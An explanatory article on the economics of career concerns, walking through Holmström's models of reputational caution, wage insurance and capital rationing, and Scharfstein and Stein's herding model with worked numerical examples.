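# How concern for reputation makes decision-makers too cautious, conformist or reckless

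## How a reputation for ability changes the risks people take

In economics, "career concerns" refers to how wanting to look able to those who decide a person's future pay, job or funding affects that person's choices today. Eugene Fama set out this idea informally, and Bengt Holmström modeled it formally in a 1982 working paper that was published in a journal only in 1999.

An employer who hires a manager does not know how able she is, and in the standard version of the theory, neither does she. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture in economics, Holmström (2016) describes how employers learn about ability from performance, while employees try to make a good impression because it may lead to promotions, pay and status. The evaluator is whoever forms that impression and acts on it, such as a boss, a board, a group of investors or a customer. The manager's reputation is the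 probability, given the evidence so far, that the evaluator assigns to her being able.

Reputation affects the risks people take because others judge their ability by the visible results of their decisions. Economists have described three ways people respond to this judgment.

Concern for reputation can make people too cautious. A surgeon who worries about her record sends the hardest patients to another hospital, although she may have been their best chance. It can also lead to reputational herding, in which people copy others because being wrong together damages a reputation less than being wrong alone. A fund manager who doubts a popular share buys it anyway, since nobody will single him out if it falls. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2018) traces the idea of herding to John Maynard Keynes's 1936 remark that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than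 to succeed unconventionally". Concern for reputation can also make people take long shots. A salesman who will lose his job unless he meets the year's target neglects his steady customers in December and chases one enormous order that he will probably not get. Economists call this gambling for resurrection when the long shot has a poor average return and the gambler takes it because nothing else can save him.

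### What success and failure do to a reputation

Suppose a manager is in her first year at a company, and she and the board both think there is a 50% chance that she is talented. She can launch a new product, which is risky because everyone will see whether it succeeds, or she can leave things as they are, which is safe and gives the board no new information about her. Talented managers succeed with such launches 80% of the time, and other managers succeed 40% of the time.

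Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her reputation after each result. If a hundred managers like her all launch, fifty have talent, and forty of those succeed. Twenty of the fifty without talent also succeed. Talented managers therefore account for forty of the sixty successes, so a success raises her reputation from 0.5 to 40/60, or 0.67. They account for only ten of the forty failures, so a failure lowers it to 0.25. She would lose 0.25 from a failure and gain only 0.17 from a success, but success is more likely. Her expected reputation after the launch is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.5, the same as before.

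Average reputation is the same after the launches as before, whatever the numbers, because the launches split the fifty talented managers into two groups without changing how many there are. If π is the starting reputation, t the success rate of talented managers and p the overall success rate, reputation becomes tπ/p after a success and (1 − t)π/(1 − p) after a failure. Weighting each by its probability gives an average of tπ + (1 − t)π = π.

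A manager's reputation for ability is what mathematicians call a martingale, meaning that the best forecast of its next value is its present value. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* puts this in everyday terms, saying that what one believes now must match one's best estimate of what one will believe later. If a board expected to think better of the manager next year, it would already have reason to think better of her today.

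People seem to understand this without doing the algebra. Agranov and Detkova (2025), in *How We Think Others Update Beliefs*, asked laboratory participants to predict how another person would revise a belief about a factual statement. When the two started from the same belief, participants expected the other person's belief to stay the same on average, however accurate the new information. When they started from different beliefs, participants expected the evidence to pull the other person towards their own view. The property therefore depends on a shared starting belief, which is missing when a manager privately knows her own ability. Chen (2015), in *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, found that such a manager always takes too many risks.

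### The payoff decides the attitude to risk

With shared beliefs, no project can raise or lower the manager's expected reputation. As Harbaugh (2023) writes in *Embarrassment Aversion*, "gambling over skill is a fair gamble". Any liking or dislike for the launch must therefore come from the curvature of her payoff from reputation. A gain in reputation helps her less than an equal loss hurts her if the payoff is concave, just as much if it is linear, and more if it is convex. Here is the same launch under five payoffs, ignoring the product's profits for now.

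| What reputation R brings her | Value if she holds back | Expected value if she launches | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| R itself (linear) | 0.500 | 0.500 | indifferent |
| Square root of R (concave) | 0.707 | 0.690 | hold back |
| R squared (convex) | 0.250 | 0.292 | launch |
| A job worth 1 if R is above 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | hold back |
| A job worth 1 if R is above 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | launch |

The odds and the evidence are the same in every row. If she values reputation by its square root, the launch is worth as much to her as a guaranteed reputation of 0.476, so she would give up 0.024 of reputation to avoid the test. If she values it by its square, she would want to take the test even if the product earned nothing.

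*Reputation without a Control Group* (2026) gives two reasons why the payoff might be concave: an already admired adviser gains little further demand or status from more admiration, or the reward rises steadily with reputation but the adviser dislikes risk in it. The payoff in that model is 2R − R². On average the new reputation R stays at π, so the expected payoff is lower than the payoff from keeping reputation fixed at π by exactly the variance of R (the average squared distance from its mean). For the launch above, that variance is 0.042. If the manager also cares about profit, she launches only when her expected gain from the product exceeds 0.042 times the weight she puts on reputation, so some profitable products are never launched.

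*Endogenous Vindication* (2025) calls this the Jensen loss, after the theorem that the average of a concave function lies below the function of the average. In its model, strong enough career concerns make advisers withhold useful advice when the payoff is concave, but not when it is linear or convex. Advisers whose ability is already known almost for certain still speak up. The launch example suggests why. If the manager's reputation starts at 0.95 instead of 0.5, the same product moves it to 0.97 or 0.86, with a variance of only 0.002, a twentieth of what it was. The caution is therefore found mostly among people whose ability the evaluator is still unsure about.

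Payoffs are convex when the big rewards go to people with reputations near the top. Harbaugh notes that a manager hoping for promotion may gain from a more variable estimate of her skill, because a middling reputation will not get her the post and a poor one would leave her only slightly worse off.

A concave payoff does not necessarily make people prefer projects that usually work, however. Harbaugh compares two gambles for someone with a starting reputation of 0.5. The near-certain gamble succeeds four times in five. Success raises the reputation to 0.6 and failure lowers it to 0.1. The long shot succeeds one time in five. Success raises the reputation to 0.9 and failure lowers it only to 0.4, since nearly everybody fails. Both gambles have an average of 0.5 and the same variance. But if the payoff is −1/R, so that looking inept hurts far more than looking brilliant helps, the expected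 loss is 4/3 for the near-certain gamble and 2/9 for the long shot. A person who dreads humiliation may therefore prefer the difficult task if doing nothing is not an option.

### When the job depends on clearing a bar

The last two rows of the table describe a dismissal threshold, the level of reputation or measured performance below which a person loses the job, the funding or the contest. If the threshold is 0.4, the manager is safe if she does nothing and has a 40% chance of losing her job if she launches the product, so launching would be foolish. If the threshold is 0.6, she is certain to be dismissed if she does nothing, so launching is her only chance of keeping her job. Neither choice depends on whether the product would be good for the company.

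Most results come in degrees, and a continuous version covers them. Let the evaluator's measure follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and spread s (its standard deviation), and let the bar stand at T. Then

chance of clearing the bar = Φ((m − T)/s),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre. Someone whose expected score is ten points above the bar, with a spread of ten, clears it 84% of the time. Double the spread and the chance falls to 69%. For someone ten points below the bar the same doubling raises the chance from 16% to 31%. Exactly at the bar the chance is one half whatever the spread.

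The formula also shows how many points a person below the bar would give up on average for the extra spread. Someone twenty points below with a spread of twenty has a 16% chance of clearing the bar, the same as someone ten points below with a spread of ten. So the person ten points short would accept any gamble that doubles the spread and lowers their average by less than ten points. A bar can therefore lead people to choose projects that lose on average, even if they don't enjoy risk or misjudge the odds.

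The meaning of spread depends on what the evaluator compares with the bar. If the board looks only at raw sales, any added luck widens s. If it looks at reputation, added luck can narrow s, because the board learns little about the manager from a result that owes almost everything to chance, so her reputation barely changes. (With normal beliefs, s² is the variance of the board's belief about her ability before the result minus the variance after it, which is zero for a coin toss.) A manager above a reputational bar may then be safer with a highly uncertain project. In Citci (2016), a chief executive has a career motive for taking excessive risk because she could lose her post if the evidence shows her to be below average. She takes it even without limited liability, which would shield her from losses, and without a pay scheme that rewards risk.

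People in danger of dismissal do not always gamble. In American football, a team has four attempts to advance the ball ten yards. On the fourth, the coach can play safe by kicking the ball away, or try for the remaining distance and risk giving the opponents a good position. *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list* (2018) used historical data on college head coaches to predict who would lose his job and who would be promoted. Coaches more likely to be promoted tried for the distance more often. Those in more danger of losing their jobs tried less often, and were also more likely to make choices that hurt their chances of winning.

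The second half of that result fits a convex payoff well. The first half contradicts the simple story about desperate people, but perhaps not the formula. In the formula, a person with a 30% chance of dismissal is still above the bar, so a wider spread of outcomes would hurt him. A gamble with the same average helps only if he is more likely than not to lose the job. Alternatively, evaluators may judge a failed fourth-down attempt more harshly than a routine kick, which would make kicking both the conformist and the cautious choice. The overall pattern fits both explanations.

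### Telling reputation apart from other motives

A manager may decline a good project simply because she dislikes uncertain income. This ordinary risk aversion would exist even if nobody saw the result, whereas reputational caution requires an observer who learns something. To separate the two, *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (2025) assumes a risk-neutral expert and sets her immediate payoffs to zero, so that only her career value and the updating of beliefs can affect her choices. In the model in *The Ecology of Risk Taking*, by Degeorge, Moselle and Zeckhauser (2004), risk-neutral people who know something about their own quality likewise choose risk strategically to improve their standing in the market.

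Harbaugh suggests a way to separate the motives in practice, which is to shrink the stakes. Ordinary aversion to risk in money should all but vanish when a bet is for pennies. Losing a friendly bet can still be embarrassing, so a reluctance that survives tiny stakes points to reputation, particularly if it grows with the part that skill plays in the bet and with the size of the audience. (The theory of loss aversion, on which people feel losses more keenly than gains, also predicts reluctance over small bets, so the skill and the audience matter to the test.)

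Concern for reputation can affect how hard people work as well as the risks they take, and much of the early theory concerned effort. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that people on a fixed wage may work hard today to persuade the market that they are good. Holmström thinks such incentives can be strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary, and sometimes so strong that employees waste time pleasing their superiors. But a manager who turns down a project may be avoiding extra work rather than protecting a reputation. To attribute the refusal to reputation, one would want to compare projects that demand the same work but differ in how much their results reveal about the manager's ability.

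Then there is prize money. Lagziel and Lehrer imagine a client who will give new funds to whichever of two investment firms earns more this year, splitting them if the firms tie. Each firm can buy a bond that pays 5% for certain or one that pays 5.1% with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.06%. Against a rival with the safe bond, the risky one wins the funds 60% of the time, and matching the rival would bring only half of them. Against a rival with the risky bond, the safe one wins 40% of the time, and matching again brings half. Both firms buy the worse bond. (Lagziel and Lehrer state this for any weight the firms put on the prize. With the expected returns put in correctly, the weight has to exceed about 16%.)

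Nobody in this example has any ability for the client to discover, although the firms' behavior looks both reckless and conformist from outside. The firms would still buy the risky bond if the client already knew everything about their skill. The manager with the product launch, however, would have no reputation left to protect if her skill were already known.

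## 1982 to 1986: why managers turn down good projects

Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that the job market gives managers a reason to work hard even when nobody can see their effort. If a manager neglects the company this year, she will look less able next year, and employers will offer her less pay. Firms therefore need to worry less than economists had supposed about managers slacking off when their contracts don't tie pay to results.

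Holmström turned this claim into a model in 1982. A manager's output each year is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck, and employers see only the total. They subtract the effort they expect from her and treat the rest as evidence of ability. Employers correctly predict how hard she will work, so her effort doesn't lead them to overestimate her ability. She still works that hard because they would mistake a drop in output for a lack of ability.

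How hard she works depends on how much employers still have to learn about her ability. Suppose they are as unsure about it as they are about the luck in one year's output. An extra unit of output in her first year then raises their estimate of her ability by half a unit in the second year, a third of a unit in the third year and a quarter in the fourth, as later results dilute it. Over a ten-year career, if she discounts each further year's pay by 10%, the resulting extra pay is worth about 1.35 units to her. The extra output is worth only one unit to the firm, so she works too hard at the start. In her last year she has no career reason to work, because there is no later pay to raise. Holmström could confirm Fama's conclusion only under the narrow assumptions that the manager doesn't mind risk, values future pay as much as present pay, and has an ability that keeps shifting, so that employers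 never finish learning about it.

Holmström argued that the job market, which is an imperfect remedy for low effort, causes managers and firms to disagree about risk. Robert Wilson and Stephen Ross had earlier modeled such disagreements, but in their models the disagreement arose only because the firm wanted the manager to carry some of its risk. Holmström pointed out that a company with many shareholders gains almost nothing from that. It could pay a manager with no future career a flat salary, and she would have no reason to choose any investments except those best for the firm. A flat salary doesn't work for a manager with a career ahead of her, because rival employers will bid for her if her reputation rises. Her future pay then depends on her reputation, even if her current contract doesn't tie her pay to results.

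### Why a manager hides a good project

In Holmström's first investment example, a manager looks through possible projects that nobody else can see. She can propose one to her superiors or report that she found nothing worth doing. They can check what she tells them about a project she proposes, but they can't check the ones she holds back. Her future wage is proportional to her reputation.

For the manager in the product launch example, launching would move her reputation from 0.5 to either 0.67 or 0.25 but leave it unchanged on average, so her expected wage is the same whether or not she launches. If she is indifferent to risk, she may as well propose whatever the firm would like best. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she is better off not launching, because a launch makes her wage uncertain without raising it on average. She therefore reports that she found no worthwhile project, no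 matter how profitable her projects are.

The manager refuses every such project because profit has no effect on her wage. Holmström thought the firm would have to give her some stake in the outcome. He doubted that ordinary shares were the best way, since they would expose her to losses as well as gains. A stock option might work better, because its holder profits when the share price rises and can let the option lapse when it falls. He left the question for later work.

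Manager and firm disagree because they care about different features of a project. The firm wants a high expected profit, which depends on the overall chance of success p and on the sums it would gain or lose. The manager's risk is the variance of her reputation. With π for her starting reputation and t for the success rate of talented managers, it is

variance of reputation = π²(t − p)²/(p(1 − p)).

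This formula does not include the sums of money, and for a given p, t does not affect the firm's expected profit. The table compares the launch with an overseas deal whose result depends mostly on exchange rates.

| | Product launch | Overseas deal |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, talented managers | 80% | 62% |
| Success rate, other managers | 40% | 58% |
| Overall chance of success (p) | 60% | 60% |
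| Firm's profit after success | $10 million | $6 million |
| Firm's loss after failure | $5 million | $8 million |
| Firm's expected profit | $4 million | $0.4 million |
| Manager's reputation after success | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Manager's reputation after failure | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Variance of her reputation | 0.042 | 0.0004 |

The launch earns the firm ten times as much on average, but it exposes the manager to a hundred times the variance. If she had to propose one, she would choose the overseas deal, where she could blame a failure on the exchange rate. In the published version of his paper, *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), Holmström describes the conflict as between the individual's return on human capital and the firm's financial return. The two returns may be only weakly related, and career motives help or harm the firm depending on how closely they align.

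The exchange rate protects the manager's reputation only if evaluators know how much it affected the result. If the board cannot tell a deal that depends on luck from one that depends on skill, it will judge a currency loss like any other failure. Greater exposure to luck then puts her reputation at risk, so a cautious manager would look for the most predictable project.

Holmström noted that the firm might also want a project to reveal which managers are able, so that it can put the right people in the right jobs. In that case the launch is worth more to the firm than its $4 million, but the manager dislikes it because it reveals that information.

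### When nobody can check the odds

So far, a manager who does not mind risk has caused no problem. In Holmström's next example, she cannot prove what she knows about a project, so even she becomes too cautious.

A manager decides whether to invest in a single project, which gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. A manager without talent succeeds half the time. A talented manager succeeds with probability s, which depends on the project and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The manager sees s but does not know whether she has talent, and employers know neither. Let z = 2s − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The expected profit is then πz, where π is the probability that she has talent, so the firm wants her to invest whenever z is above 0. Since talented and untalented managers are equally likely to see a high z, employers learn nothing about her talent from the decision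 to invest, only from the result.

Suppose employers expect managers to follow the firm's wishes and invest whenever z is above 0. Among managers who invest, the talented ones then succeed three times in four on average, and the others half the time. A success raises a manager's reputation from 0.5 to 0.375/0.625, or 0.6, and a failure lowers it to 0.125/0.375, or 0.33.

A manager who sees a z of exactly 0 knows that her project has a 50% chance of success, but employers think that somebody who invests has a 62.5% chance. If she invests, her expected reputation is halfway between 0.6 and 0.33, or about 0.467. That is below the 0.5 she keeps by holding back, so she holds back. A manager with a slightly better project does the same, because her expected reputation after investing is 0.467 + 0.067z, which reaches 0.5 only when z is 0.5.

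Employers can work this out too. If they expect managers to invest only when z is above 0.5, they judge those who invest by a higher standard, so a success brings a reputation of 0.64 and a failure brings 0.2. A manager with a z of 0.5 now loses on average by investing, and the break-even point rises to 0.75. Once employers expect that, it rises to 0.875, and so on towards 1.

Each step moves the cutoff halfway to 1 because a manager breaks even only when her project is as good as the average project employers expect from those who invest. If everyone with a z above c invests, that average is (1 + c)/2, and managers with a z between c and the average would do better not to invest. The only stable cutoff is 1, at which nobody invests. This holds for any starting reputation strictly between 0 and 1. A real company doesn't have to go through these steps, since managers and employers who reason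 this way go straight to a cutoff of 1.

Holmström compared the result to George Akerlof's 1970 account of the market for used cars, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from "lemons". Buyers offer a price based on the average car, so the owners of better cars withdraw and the average falls. In Holmström's case, managers with below-average projects withdraw, even though the projects they abandon are profitable. This raises the average, which leaves more of the remaining managers below it. The firm expects to earn 0.125 from a manager with a reputation of 0.5 who invests whenever z is above 0. That falls to 0.094 with a cutoff of 0.5, to 0.055 with a cutoff of 0.75, and eventually to nothing as the cutoff keeps rising.

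The collapse happens only if employers cannot verify z. If they could see that z was 0, they would know that talent made no difference to that project, and the manager's reputation would stay at 0.5 whatever happened. With any other visible z, her reputation could rise or fall but would still average 0.5, so a manager who did not mind risk would have no reason to refuse the project.

Her complete refusal to invest also depends on her present pay having no link to results, and even a small link prevents it. Suppose she has one more year to work and values next year's pay as much as this year's. A 2.7% share of the project's profits and losses would then hold the cutoff at 0.5, and a share of about 17% would lower it to 0.1. No profit share lowers it to 0, so some excess caution remains. A project at that cutoff has zero expected profit, and a share of zero cannot make up for the expected damage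 to her reputation. A flat bonus for investing could lower the cutoff to 0. With Holmström's numbers, the bonus would need to be about 0.008, a fifteenth of what the firm expects to earn from her decisions.

### Insuring the manager against a bad reputation

*Managerial Incentives and Capital Management* (Holmström and Ricart i Costa, 1986) answered the open question of what contract a firm should offer a manager who dislikes risk and whose ability employers learn about over time. As Campbell, Chan and Marino (1988) describe the model in *Incentive Contracts for Managers Who Discover and Manage Investment Projects*, the manager works for an initial period, then sees a signal of what a new investment would be worth and decides whether to go ahead. Her ability affects what the investment earns but not how good her signal is; Holmström and Ricart i Costa describe her as having no forecasting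 ability. Employers therefore learn nothing about her ability from her decision, but they do learn about it from the result, so the investment is partly a test of it. In the 1984 working paper version, she can withhold information about returns but cannot misrepresent it.

If the firm pays a manager what she seems to be worth, she vetoes too many projects. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, argues that she does this because she dislikes risk and fears discovering that she has little ability. The firm can bear this risk much better than she can. Ideally, it would promise her a wage of 0.5 every year, whatever people came to think of her.

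But that promise does not stop her from leaving. If the launch succeeds and her reputation rises to 0.67, a rival will offer her 0.67, and her employer has to match the offer or lose her. If the launch fails and her reputation falls to 0.25, no rival will offer more than 0.25, so she stays. The best available contract therefore raises her wage after a success, because the firm cannot hold it down, and does not cut it after a failure, even though her market value has fallen.

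Holmström and Ricart i Costa describe this wage as an option on the value of the manager's human capital. She can claim her market value when it is high and still receive the guaranteed wage when it is low. The option is on her own reputation, whereas Holmström had earlier suggested an option on the company's stock.

The insurance costs the firm an expected 0.1, because after a failure, which has a 40% chance, it pays 0.5 to a manager worth 0.25. The firm can recover this by paying her 0.4 in her first year instead of 0.5. Over two years she then expects a total of 1.0 with or without the insurance, but the insured wages vary less. If she values each year's wage at its square root, the insured career is worth 1.405 to her and the uninsured one 1.397, so she accepts the lower starting wage.

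Once she has the insurance, she wants to launch. If she holds back, she earns 0.5. If she launches, she earns 0.67 after a success and 0.5 after a failure, so her expected wage is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.6. The wage floor has made her payoff from reputation convex. Even a very timid manager would want to go ahead, because no result leaves her worse off than doing nothing.

Profit still has no effect on her wage, so she would be just as keen on a launch that gained the firm $1 million if it succeeded and lost it $5 million if it failed, an average loss of $1.4 million. With insurance, she also prefers the projects that test her ability most severely, which she avoided without it. The overseas deal would raise her expected wage only to 0.51, because its result reveals so little about her ability.

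### Why firms ration capital

Managers insured in this way will ask for money for almost any project. The firm could charge each manager interest on the capital she uses and leave the decision to her, or it could ration capital, with headquarters choosing which proposals to fund. Holmström and Ricart i Costa found rationing strictly better. In their 1984 version, they found that rationing is also more efficient than charging an interest rate that varies with the amount of capital a manager uses.

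The launch example suggests why charging a manager for going ahead with a project works badly. Launching raises her expected wage by 0.1, whether the launch earns the firm $4 million or loses it $1.4 million. If she cares only about her average wage, a charge on her pay of less than 0.1 deters neither launch, and a larger one deters both. The charge would separate good launches from bad ones only if her pay also rose with the profits, but then she would bear the risk that the insurance was meant to remove. It is simpler for her superiors to assess a project's prospects and decide for themselves, which they can do because she cannot misrepresent a project she proposes. Holmström had remarked in 1982 that companies might centralize investment decisions as much to evaluate their managers properly as to control which projects go ahead.

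In the 1984 version, the best rule also accepts fewer investments than the firm would if it approved everything that earned more than its cost of capital. Holmström and Ricart i Costa present this as matching what companies commonly do. The limits of the manager's insurance help explain the stricter rule. Because rivals bid up the wages of managers who succeed, the firm cannot spread a manager's pay evenly over good and bad results, and she still bears some risk each time it approves a project. The project has to earn enough to make up for that risk as well as for the capital.

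The 1986 paper therefore only partly supports the claim that career concerns make managers invest too little. They do so without the insurance, but under the best contract the manager wants to invest too much, and headquarters restrains her. Rasmusen's summary includes both results. Caruana and Celentani (2002), in *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation*, list the paper among those that predict overinvestment, provided the manager's risk aversion is low enough. They also quote its remark that "reputation is the source rather than the resolution of incentive problems", which is nearly the opposite of Fama's position.

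The proviso about risk aversion matters only when the floor is below 0.5, because a manager with a floor at 0.5 cannot lose by launching. With a floor of 0.3, her expected wage from the launch is 0.52, but a failure would cost her 0.2. If she values her wage by its square root, she slightly prefers to launch. If her payoff from a wage w is −1/w, so that low wages hurt her far more, she prefers to hold back. Whether a partly insured manager wants to launch therefore depends on how much of the fall in her wage the firm covers and how risk-averse she is.

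An outsider who sees a company fund few projects can't tell whether its managers are hiding projects or its headquarters is rejecting them. Rasmusen collected some evidence on this question. Robert Hayes and David Garvin, writing in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1982, reported companies that demanded pretax returns of 30% or more on new investments while earning less than 20% on their existing ones. In a survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 firms, 80% thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high, and 37% thought that the exaggeration was deliberate. This looks more like eager managers facing a strict headquarters than like managers hiding projects. But it fits the 1986 model only loosely, because managers in that model can stay silent but cannot exaggerate.

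Rasmusen himself had an explanation for the strictness that needs no career concerns at all. Suppose a company earns 100 from its present methods, while the average new idea would earn 90. The true values of new ideas vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15, and the staff's estimates miss the true value by a similar amount. An idea that the staff value at 105 probably owes some of its high score to a lucky error, and its true value is more likely to be around 97.5. The company should therefore reject anything with an estimate below 110. With normal distributions the rule is

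required estimate = value of present methods + (variance of errors/variance of true values) × (value of present methods − average value of new ideas).

A more successful company should be stricter still. If its present methods earn 110, it should require an estimate of 130, which doubles the margin over present earnings from 10 to 20. A company whose present methods are worse than the average new idea should abandon them and start again. In Rasmusen's argument, successful firms are therefore cautious and unsuccessful ones ready to change, although nobody is worried about looking incompetent. Finding this pattern among real companies is not enough to show that reputation causes it.

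### What could reverse the caution

Holmström ended his discussion of risk with reasons managers might be less cautious than his examples suggest. One is that the payoff from reputation may be convex even without a wage floor when employers give the biggest jobs to the people they think ablest. Suppose a manager with reputation R earns R running a small division and 3R − 1 running a large one, where ability makes more difference. At a reputation of 0.5, she earns 0.5 in either job. If the launch succeeds, she moves to the large division and earns 1.0, and if it fails, she stays in the small one and earns 0.25. Her expected wage from launching is 0.7, more than the 0.5 she earns now, so she wants to launch.

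In *Incentives, Reputation and the Allocation of Authority*, Englmaier, Filipi and Singh (2010) examined how a firm should respond in each case. When pay rises ever more steeply with perceived talent, managers are willing to act on what they know in order to stand out, and the firm can give them more authority with less performance pay. When managers mainly fear damaging their reputations, they prefer a standard course of action that reveals nothing about them. The firm then does best to offer larger rewards for success and keep more decisions for itself. Centralized control can therefore be a response to either timid or overeager managers.

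Another exception arises when managers know more about their own ability than employers do. Holmström observed that a talented manager whom the market undervalues would be willing to take risks to prove herself. In the product launch, a manager who knows she is talented expects success 80% of the time and has an expected reputation of 0.58 after launching. One who knows she lacks talent expects success only 40% of the time and has an expected reputation of 0.42. If holding back left both managers' reputations at 0.5, only the talented one would launch.

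But employers would notice this and treat holding back as a sign that a manager had no talent. Her reputation after doing nothing would fall towards zero. She would then prefer to launch as well, since 0.42 is better than nothing, and the firm would get launches from people who expected to fail more often than not. Holmström noted that risk-taking would also become a sign of talent if talented managers tended to see better projects. Both of his examples depend on employers not holding inaction against a manager, and in that case they would.

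A firm could try to undo these effects by tying pay closely to results. Campbell and colleagues examined managers whose signals tell them something about their own ability as well as about the project. A suitable share of the returns would lead these managers to make the right decisions, but competition between employers disrupts this arrangement. A rival can always offer a lower salary and a larger share, which appeals most to managers whose employers undervalue them. Campbell and colleagues propose letting each manager choose her own performance target and giving those who choose a higher target a larger share of the returns above it. Each manager's choice then reveals what she knows. This works only if managers do not mind risk, so it would not help the cautious manager Holmström began with.

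Caruana and Celentani also allowed firms to tie each year's pay to that year's results, in a model where managers learn privately whether they can forecast a project's success. This reduced the distortions but did not eliminate them. Managers with a poor initial reputation invested too much, those with a middling reputation invested too little, and those with a high enough reputation made the right decisions. Firms sometimes had to pay generously after poor results to get good decisions early in a manager's career.

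## 1990 to 1995: why managers copy their peers

Holmström's managers decide alone, so the evaluator has only their own results to go on. Most real managers have peers who face similar decisions, and an evaluator can compare them. Two papers showed that such comparisons can make managers copy one another even when they know of a better option. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, described managers who ignore useful private information and copy others to protect their standing in the job market, which is rational for them but wasteful for everyone else. Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, found that managers may also conform because an evaluator can measure a manager more accurately when many others are doing the same thing.

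### How agreement comes to look like ability

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to build a factory in the same new market. The market is equally likely to turn out good or bad, and everyone will eventually learn which. The first company's manager decides publicly, and then the second company's manager decides. Each manager has a 50% chance of being talented, but neither knows their own talent. Each also receives a private forecast. A talented manager's forecast is right 80% of the time and an untalented manager's is right 50% of the time, so a forecast from a manager of unknown talent is right 65% of the time. Both managers care only about their reputations. The numbers are invented, but the structure follows Scharfstein and Stein's model as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) set it out in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*.

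The model has one more assumption, and much depends on it. Talented managers are looking at the same real evidence, so if both managers are talented they receive the same forecast, and a fifth of the time it misleads them both. An untalented manager's forecast is pure noise, unrelated to anyone else's. (Scharfstein and Stein need talented managers' errors to be only partly correlated. Perfect correlation keeps the arithmetic short.)

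The first manager acts on her forecast. If she is right, her reputation rises to 0.62, and if she is wrong, it falls to 0.29. She is right 65% of the time when she follows the forecast, so her expected reputation is 0.5. Going against the forecast would lower it to 0.40.

Now suppose she builds, and the second manager's forecast is bad. He can tell from her decision that her forecast was good. The two forecasts are equally reliable as far as he knows, so they cancel out, and he thinks the market has a 50% chance of being good.

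The disagreement also gives him reason to doubt his own talent. Two talented managers never disagree, so either only she is talented, only he is, or neither is. These cases are equally likely, which gives him a one in three chance of being talented. If he holds back and evaluators realize that his forecast contradicted hers, his reputation will average 0.33, whatever happens to the market.

If he builds, evaluators who expect him to act on his forecast will think it agreed with hers. The middle column of the table gives his reputation after each outcome when evaluators have that expectation. The last column gives the same figures when talented managers make their mistakes independently.

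| After the first manager builds | Talented managers err together | Talented managers err independently |
|---|---|---|
| He builds and the market is good (right together) | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| He builds and the market is bad (wrong together) | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| He holds back and the market is bad (right alone) | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| He holds back and the market is good (wrong alone) | 0.13 | 0.29 |

If the market is equally likely to be good or bad, his reputation will average 0.56 if he builds and 0.33 if he holds back, so he builds. If both managers are wrong, his reputation falls by only 0.04, because able people who study the same evidence sometimes make the same mistake. Scharfstein and Stein called this "sharing the blame". His reputation falls by 0.37 if he alone is wrong, and rises by only 0.03 if he alone is right, because his disagreement with the first manager has already counted against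 him.

Evaluators can work this out too. Once they know that he will build whatever he forecasts, they learn nothing from seeing him build, and his reputation stays at 0.5 instead of rising to an average of 0.56. He still has no reason to hold back, because if he did, evaluators would take it as a sign of a contrary forecast and his reputation would average 0.33. He therefore builds regardless of his forecast, and nobody who watches him can learn what it was.

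This costs the second manager's company money. Suppose a factory earns $4 million in a good market and loses $6 million in a bad one. The first manager's good forecast gives her a 65% chance of a good market and an expected profit of $0.5 million, so building is in her company's interest. The second manager knows that the chance is only 50% once he takes his own forecast into account, but he still builds, at an expected loss to his company of $1 million.

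Herding can just as easily stop a good investment. Suppose a factory earns $6 million in a good market and loses $4 million in a bad one. A first manager with a bad forecast is right not to invest. A second manager with a good forecast then expects a profit of $1 million, but he doesn't invest either. Scharfstein and Stein's managers err in whichever direction the first manager went, whereas Holmström's erred only towards doing nothing.

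The pressure to agree also depends on the first manager's reputation. Suppose the second manager's reputation is still 0.5 but the first manager's is 0.8. Contradicting her would leave him with an average reputation of 0.17. If her reputation were 0.2, contradicting her would leave him with 0.44, a much smaller loss. In a variant of the model with more kinds of forecast, Ottaviani and Sørensen likewise found herding more likely when the first manager has a better reputation. They also found it more likely when talented and untalented managers differ little in ability.

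### What happens if able managers do not err together

Scharfstein and Stein believed that their result depended on correlated errors. The last column of the table suggests why. If talented managers' forecasts are independent once the state of the market is given, two talented managers can disagree, so a manager's reputation depends only on whether he was right, not on whether he agreed with the other manager. With even odds on the market, he expects 0.45 whether he builds or holds back, so he may as well follow his own forecast, and there is no herding.

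Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this indifference is a coincidence that requires the market to have started with exactly even odds (or, in the general version of the model, with the one prior probability at which a forecast carries no information about its recipient's talent). If everyone initially thought the market had a 55% chance of being good, then after one good forecast and one bad one, the second manager is back at 55%. Building now gives him an expected reputation of 0.47 and holding back gives 0.43, so he ignores his forecast and builds. If his company would gain $4 million in a good market and lose $6 million in a bad one, it should expect to lose $0.5 million. He is betting on the likelier outcome because he wants evaluators to see that he was right, not because he wants to share blame with anyone.

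Even odds at the start only delay herding. If the first two managers both build and a third has a bad forecast, the third thinks the market has a 65% chance of being good. Building gives an expected reputation of 0.50 and holding back gives 0.40. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that herding is certain to begin in a long enough line of managers with independent forecasts, whatever the initial odds. They also gave an example in which managers sometimes receive an uninformative forecast. The second manager can then herd even when the initial odds are even and errors are independent.

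They considered this a strength of the theory, because it explains why people cluster even if able people don't make the same unpredictable mistakes. On this account, correlated errors add to a tendency to herd that already exists, and they matter most when managers know something about their own ability.

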